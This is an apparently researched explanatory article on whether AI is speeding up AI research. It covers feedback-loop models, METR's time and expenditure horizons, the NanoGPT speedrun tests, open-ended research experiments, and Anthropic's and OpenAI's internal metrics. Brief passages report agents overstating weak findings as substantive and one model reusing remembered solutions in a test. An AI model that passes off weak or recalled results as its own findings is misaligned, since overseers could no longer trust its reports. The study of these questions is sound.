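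The equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one instantly. In reality, someone has to design, train and test a better model before it can do research. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the "generation time". Each trip adds a finite improvement, so unlimited growth before a given date would take infinitely many trips. For them all to fit before that date, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

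The time each trip around the loop takes would also have to shrink quickly. If successive trips take two years, one year, six months and so on, halving each time, they all fit into four years. If the nth trip takes 2/n years, so that the first four take two years, one year, eight months and six months, the total has no limit and singular growth never arrives. Any minimum trip time, even a day, also rules out singular growth. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely, because designing better pre-training takes months and developing new chipmaking equipment takes decades.

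We cannot tell from doubling times which case applies. If a loop always takes six months and multiplies capability by 2, then by 4, then by 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. As this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but the loop still runs only twice a year, so growth is superexponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

If the generation time falls for a while and then reaches its minimum, growth may speed up and settle at a faster exponential rate. The time horizon chart could then show a straight line that steepens and stays straight. A steady doubling time since 2024 therefore doesn't prove that feedback is absent, though reasoning-model training explains the same shape without feedback.

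Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An elasticity above one, as in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, would be some evidence of an explosion, but the elasticity could fall later. Like Lewis, he points out that whether growth looks superexponential can depend on the choice of scale.

### How horizons can accelerate without feedback

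Horizons can grow superexponentially even if research proceeds at a steady pace and AI does none of it. The simplest case uses a model of failure from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, in which an agent has a constant rate of failure, λ, for each hour that the task takes a person. The chance of getting through a task of t hours is

p = e^(−λt)

Setting p to one half gives the 50% horizon:

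h = ln 2 / λ

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. If λ, the agent's constant failure rate, halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months.

Now suppose that λ falls by equal amounts instead. An agent might fail for ten separate reasons, each causing 0.1 failures an hour, and its developers might fix two of them every year:

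| Year | Failures per hour (λ) | 50% horizon | Doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 42 minutes | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 52 minutes | 37 months |
| 2 | 0.6 | 69 minutes | 29 months |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 h 44 min | 21 months |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 h 28 min | 12 months |
| 5 | 0 | unlimited | |

The developers do the same amount of work every year, but the doubling time keeps shrinking because fixing two problems removes a growing share of the remaining failures, from a fifth when ten problems remain to half when four remain. The horizon becomes infinite in year five, when the last two problems are fixed.

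METR's recorded horizons have not followed this path. GPT-4o's horizon of 5 minutes corresponds to about 8.3 failures an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to 0.7, and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 0.13. Over about nine months, the rate fell by 7.6 failures an hour between the first two models, then by less than 0.6 over a similar period between the last two. The example therefore does not explain the 2024 speed-up. It is more relevant to future shortening of doubling times, when agents may have only a few common causes of failure left.

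The assumption of a constant failure rate is itself doubtful. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, but a later version of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a ratio of a sixth to a quarter. A failure rate that is constant throughout a task but lower in newer models would explain why the two horizons have grown at similar rates, but so would any success curve that moves to longer tasks without changing shape.

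Ord has since given up the idea. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success curves cannot establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose agents fail at a rate of two per hour on half the tasks and 0.2 per hour on the other half. Attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail sooner, so the remaining attempts are increasingly at easy tasks, and the average failure rate falls even though it is constant within every task. Zhao also compared repeated attempts at the same tasks. For five frontier models on TH1, these comparisons suggest that the failure rate does not simply decline within a task and may rise, but this result depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify.

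This dispute changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Suppose the failure rate declines during a task so that p = e^(−μt^0.7), where μ scales the rate at every point. Halving μ then makes the horizon 2.7 times as long, instead of twice as long. If the failure rate rises during a task, halving μ less than doubles the horizon. In both cases, the horizon has no limit once μ reaches zero.

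### An unlimited horizon at finite capability

Agents could also become able to do work of any length by learning to repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake an hour that would make the task fail if left unfixed. If it never notices these mistakes, its 50% horizon is 42 minutes. If it catches and fixes 90% of them, the horizon is about seven hours, and at 99% it is about 69 hours. At 100%, the horizon has no limit, and reaching 100% on a certain kind of task is hard but requires only a finite improvement.

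In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares horizons with the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite at 100% reliability. An agent with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would be perfectly reliable only at the kinds of task in the test, and it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity.

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if agents become able to handle work of any length by some date, their horizons must grow faster than any exponential before then, whether or not AI helped with the research. People do not meet this standard on METR's tests, where their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. That decline is slower than a constant failure rate predicts, perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes. If agents learn the same skill, their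 horizons could rise sharply without any change in the pace of research.

### How diminishing returns can hide a loop

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, research effort has to triple every year just to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling. Suppose a company triples its effort one year by hiring people and buying chips. The next year it only doubles its staff and chips, but AI makes them 1.5 times as productive. Effort has tripled again, so the trend line stays straight. But AI supplied 37% of that year's growth in research effort, measured in logarithms, and progress would have slowed without it.

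It is just as easy to credit AI with a speedup it didn't cause. If the company had tripled its staff and chips in the first year and quadrupled them in the second, the trend would have steepened without any help from AI. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how much research AI adds when staff and chips stay the same.

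## Experiments on how much AI speeds up research work

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI adds when the staff stay the same. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, and randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers thought it had taken about 80. They misjudged the time by a factor of about 1.5, which is a good reason to distrust estimates based on people's reports about their own work. The slowdown result is now out of date because METR tested models from early 2025, when the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. The developers were also writing software rather than doing AI research.

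METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial and concludes that newer models probably speed developers up by a meaningful amount. METR could not say by how much, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

This kind of selection can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks, and the measured saving is about 8%.

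Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose three tasks take 90 minutes each by hand, or four and a half hours in total. With three agents working in parallel, each task takes two hours, but the developer finishes all three in that time. A trial that times each task separately would record a slowdown, even though the developer finished the work more than twice as fast.

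METR now considers this type of trial unreliable and is changing the design. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data because of selection effects.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing people and agents by what they achieve with the same amount of money. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a human would make the same improvement. The agent would make a larger improvement than the human on a smaller budget, and a smaller one on a larger budget. The agent's costs include running the model and the computing power for its experiments. Unlike a time horizon, this measure specifies how much the agent may spend.

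METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026, in 82 steps. The model is far smaller than frontier models, but the work is similar in kind. Muon, a training method invented for NanoGPT, is now widely used.

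To estimate how much human labour an improvement takes, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They reported spending 142 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on each record from its code and discussion, then scaled these estimates up because they were lower than the hours the contributors had reported. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

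Six models then worked alone for up to five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of about $10,000 and access to 32 GPUs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran the code, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5, at $2,300 with a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8, at $3,300 with a gain of about 1.5%.

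METR also calculated where the curves would cross if human labour cost $1,000 or $10,000 per 1%. The agent and the human have made the same gain where their curves cross, so these crossings give two more points on each agent's curve. The table uses these points to compare GPT-5.5 with a human whose labour costs $2,500 per 1%, METR's main estimate.

| Money spent | Gain by GPT-5.5 | Gain by a human |
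|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.5 starts well ahead of a human, but the two are level at $2,300. With another $7,100, GPT-5.5 improves by 0.02 percentage points, while a human would improve by nearly three.

METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches quickly picks them bare, and sending it back to the same tree achieves little, so a company cannot double the gain by running the agent twice. If agents could reach every branch that people can, their curve might never fall below the human one, in which case there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

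METR thinks its setup wasted money, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But even if Claude Opus 4.8 had cost nothing to run, its 1.5% gain would have replaced only about 24 hours of human work, worth less than $4,000. METR estimates that people have put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun, worth about $250,000.

The cost of human progress is the least certain part of the calculation. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, and did not assign this time to any particular record. Spread over his 18 records, it comes to about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records in the interviews. Counting it could double the cost of human progress and lengthen the agents' horizons. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if human progress cost $10,000 per 1%, and $120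 if it cost $1,000 per 1%.

Some of the agents' gains were also of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its training logs to see what took time. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target score, which the contest's rules allow but which wouldn't help anyone train a better model. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models than the changes people make.

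METR tried to make sure that the agents had discovered these improvements themselves. It excluded earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, because Claude Opus 4.7 had applied later improvements that it remembered from training. METR also asked the models about records set after the March 2026 starting point, and none of them knew any. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on the speedrun, and such training would make an agent look better at new problems than it is.

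METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. These models might do considerably better, since the older models tested gained nothing and the newer ones gained something. The results cannot give a doubling time for expenditure horizons, though, because the earliest values are zero.

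### Open-ended research questions

On the speedrun, an agent has a set measure to improve and can find out within minutes whether a change has worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research where the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

Other groups had tried this by submitting papers written by AI to conferences without telling the reviewers. One such paper, from a system called Zochi, got into the main proceedings of a major language-research conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes.

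Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for GPUs and full access to the web. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more detail than an ordinary reviewer.

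The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They rated originality highest, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. They took the poor results as proof that the ideas were wrong and presented this as a substantive finding.

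More money would probably not have saved the papers, because both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

Kirgis and colleagues instructed the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Current models can apparently recognise many of the faults in a piece of research, but agents built on them still fail to see that they should start again.

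Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures. They saw nearly all the same ones.

The experiment covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors took months, and nobody asked a researcher to answer either question in six days for comparison. The rejections therefore show that these agents could not take over a whole project, but they don't show how the agents compare with a person who has the same deadline.

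### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

On the first task, Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's more favourable overall assessment, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a model can meet the bar without producing an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use.

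The change over the year is at least as informative as the current level. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the speedrun or in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, so those results may already understate how well agents can choose and plan research. But a growth rate can't be calculated from a change between verbal grades, and nobody knows whether judgement is improving as quickly as coding. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

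### How much judgement limits the loop

The speedrun interviews give some idea of how much poor judgement could slow a feedback loop. One contributor spent about 25 hours on a record that cut training time by 0.7%. About 20 of those hours went on exploring ideas, most of which failed, and only three to five on tuning the one that worked. If an agent had instantly done everything except the exploring, the contributor would have finished only 1.25 times as fast. Another record took 16 hours, almost all spent tuning an idea from a published paper, so an agent could have done nearly all of the work.

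AI's effect on research depends on how much of the work is finding new ideas. METR estimates that an original improvement to NanoGPT takes about eight times as much human effort per 1% gain as one copied from elsewhere. If AI is mainly good at adapting and tuning known ideas, it may speed up a company catching up with its rivals much more than one that has to find new methods.

Agents can partly make up for weak judgement by trying many things, as long as each attempt costs little. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its speedrun solution, each of which took only a couple of minutes to train. METR notes that a company working at the frontier may have to spend millions of dollars before it learns whether a change to pre-training works. At $1 million per test, 650 attempts would cost $650 million. Researchers can reduce the cost by, for example, testing ideas on small models first, and some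 frontier work, including much of what happens after pre-training, is inexpensive to test.

Ease of checking does not fully explain why agents succeed at some tasks more than others, however. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models, even though people can test such code.

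In the speedrun, METR found that each 1% improvement kept taking people about the same number of hours as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This suggests a stronger feedback loop. If AI research in general got no harder as methods improved, even a little help from AI would meet the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it.

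The speedrun test and the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also don't test people and AI working together, which is how most researchers use AI. A person who is good at choosing ideas and an agent that tests them quickly could achieve more together than either could alone. If so, AI may already contribute more than its results on solo projects suggest. But the 2025 trial showed that people can also be slower with AI than without it.

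METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI help on this kind of problem would be very informative but difficult to organise. It would probably also run into the trouble that spoiled the follow-up trial, because the researchers who gain most from agents have the most reason to refuse to work without them.

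## What the AI companies' own records show

Controlled experiments on researchers working with AI are hard to run, but AI companies can observe such work every day. Their records include counts of lines of code, agents' success rates and estimates of how much of the work AI leads. The companies choose which figures to publish, and none of the figures measures research progress directly.

### AI-written code

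Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 80% is the share of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software, not people. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

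The share of code written by AI does not measure how much more work gets done. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% and output has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, the share is also 80%, but output has grown fivefold.

Anthropic also reports how much code its typical engineer merges per day. This amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, so AI did not noticeably raise it in 2024, when public models began to improve faster. It then rose to about 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Most of the rise therefore came after October 2025, the month to which METR dates the speed-up inside Anthropic.

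Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and it takes on some work that would not have been worth paying a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would presumably never have given an engineer four years for this, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of engineering. Much of the new code may also go into Anthropic's commercial products, where it does little to speed up research.

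### From more code to faster research

If a researcher spends half the time coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, the rest of the work limits the overall speed-up to

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude now produces it.

The calculation assumes that each project needs as much code as before, so the researcher would produce only 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's eightfold figure is for code produced, so its staff must be writing far more code for each hour's worth of other work. The gain in research depends on how useful the extra code is.

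Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate that gain in July 2026. He started with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents reflect his assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and they imply that each extra line of code adds less to research output than the one before. If researchers now produce eight times as much code and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

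Kwa found that the answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes. The table applies his model to three cases in which code output rises eightfold.

| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| As in the formula above (1) | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
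| Well (2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers soon have enough of it and turn to that work instead, so they would write eight times as much code only if coding became enormously faster. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend most of their day coding. Kwa thinks coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times as fast as before, which would rule out the most severe bottlenecks.

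The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding matters more. If the true share was a third, the gain would be 2x. Kwa also assumes that people divide their time in the way that most helps research, and that each line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a central value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the research gain to about 2.1x. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for all this and for AI helping less with the most important code, was 2.5x. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other person did.

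Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Nate Rush accepted that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. If Claude's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase falls to about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's formula gives a research gain of 1.6x. Rush was also less sure that the average describes researchers, since Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months.

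Kwa's best reply is that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output stood at 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to eight times cannot come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordy AI code. This is a good answer to the concern that AI code is longer, but a weaker one to the concern that it is less useful, because people may ask for more and more code of little value as agents make it easier to produce.

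Research also needs chips, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI progress by less than 2.8 times. Kwa estimated an overall speed-up of about 1.8x, using a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. If the exponent is instead labour's share of the cost of developing a model, about a third, the speed-up is 1.4x. Anthropic judged in April that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. On Kwa's figures, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, which he thought could happen within about a year.

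### Asking the staff

The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without any AI. They considered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the figure should leave out most of the work that exists only because AI made it easy. But respondents had to guess how long their projects would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's trial guessed badly. Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower.

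Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey to argue nearly the opposite. Its February 2026 risk report cited the answers as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate because the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions could have affected the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

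METR agreed with the conclusion, but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits this judgement to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

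A survey about whether AI can replace researchers can also miss a partial speed-up, because respondents could all be getting twice as much done with Claude and still truthfully answer that it cannot do their jobs.

### Tests on research work

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

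Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. For example, people had already spent nearly two years tuning the NanoGPT code, and Claude Opus 4.8 could make it only about 1.5% faster. The code used to train frontier models is probably closer to NanoGPT than to the starting code in Anthropic's test, since companies have strong reasons to optimise it. The comparison between models is still useful because each starts from the same code, and the gains grew very quickly.

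Anthropic also tested whether Claude's judgement was improving. It found 129 points in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

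The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the researcher chose badly one time in ten, Claude Mythos Preview would do better than the researcher on about a quarter of all decisions. Such a model could be very useful as a second opinion but still a poor replacement for the researcher.

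Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The project fits the pattern of the speedrun and the NeurIPS questions, in which agents did best when they had a score to improve.

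### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

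Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4 at once. A change in what people write on Slack could also affect the ratings.

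The index also measures who does the work, not how much time this saves, so the same values can fit different speedups. Suppose its percentages are shares of the time the work used to take, with 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below. Suppose also that AL4 work now takes a tenth of the human time it once did, and work below AL3 takes as long as ever. Staff would then get through 2.2 times as much work if AI saves half the time on AL3 work, but only 1.4 times as much if it saves a tenth.

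Outsiders could learn more if other companies adopted the index. Anthropic says other developers could reproduce it and third parties could validate the results (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company also plans to publish its measurements regularly and bring in independent evaluators (Raj, *AI is now building AI*).

### OpenAI's "research intern"

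On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The announcement included data on how heavily OpenAI's research staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. But an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does, and a researcher who starts four agents on the same problem may use only one result.

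Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. This is closer to a measure of research output, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot, and more chips allow more experiments even if agents contribute nothing. OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of progress to match these figures.

One small piece of evidence is harder to explain by a larger budget. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though OpenAI does not say how much time this saved.

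OpenAI is less far along in handing over whole projects. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of several lengths, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents that need help are still useful, but the time people spend helping them limits how many tasks one researcher can run at once.

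### Naam's counter-reading

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that a runaway feedback loop is not close. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The lower end of that range matches the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, once it is corrected for labour's share of research costs. With that correction, each ECI point raises research effort by about 3%, a fifth of the 15% required.

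Naam estimated that the time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July, while the best models' horizons on METR's tests reached many hours. He also argued that AI progress had not kept accelerating, as it should if each generation of models sped up work on the next more than the previous generation had.

OpenAI's agents may have kept improving even though their horizon stayed flat. A horizon set at 80% success would not move if success on four-hour tasks rose from 40% to 60%, although researchers would benefit. People also give better agents harder work. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of their tasks are hard. Their overall success rate is 84%. If they improve to 95% and 70% but half their tasks are now hard, the overall rate falls to 82.5%. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks, but those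 tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

Newer data support Naam's view of how far real work lags behind benchmarks. His November article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds figures from Google to those on the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

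Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, takes the opposite view in the same article. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but have since solved famous open problems. If so, a low success rate on research tasks today might not last long. But a model can check many steps of a proof with little compute, while some research ideas can only be tested with a frontier training run.

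The main challenge to Naam's claim about the rate of progress is METR's finding, published on 5 November, that progress inside Anthropic has become about twice as fast since October 2025. METR thinks AI caused most of the speedup. The steady rise in public models' ECI scores had given Naam little reason to expect this.

Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view that week. It told prospective investors in its S-1, the filing that precedes a sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than more computing power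 or other inputs.

A share offering gives a company reasons both to advertise its progress and to disclose risks, so the filing is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its models had not yet crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company invited METR to check that claim. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

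## METR's investigation of the speed-up inside Anthropic

During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR investigated whether the company was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether something was likely to slow it down. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story carried by NDTV, also mentions disagreements within the team.

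According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

The investigation occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress. It also met often with the two Anthropic researchers who, in its view, knew most about measuring the acceleration.

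The investigation had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on scores from Anthropic. The company withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive. Midway through the investigation, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

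METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR's table of the evidence it could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

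The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the investigation. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

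### The estimate from benchmark scores

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. Since October 2025, the AECI of Anthropic's models has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR equates the past year's progress with that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the versions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

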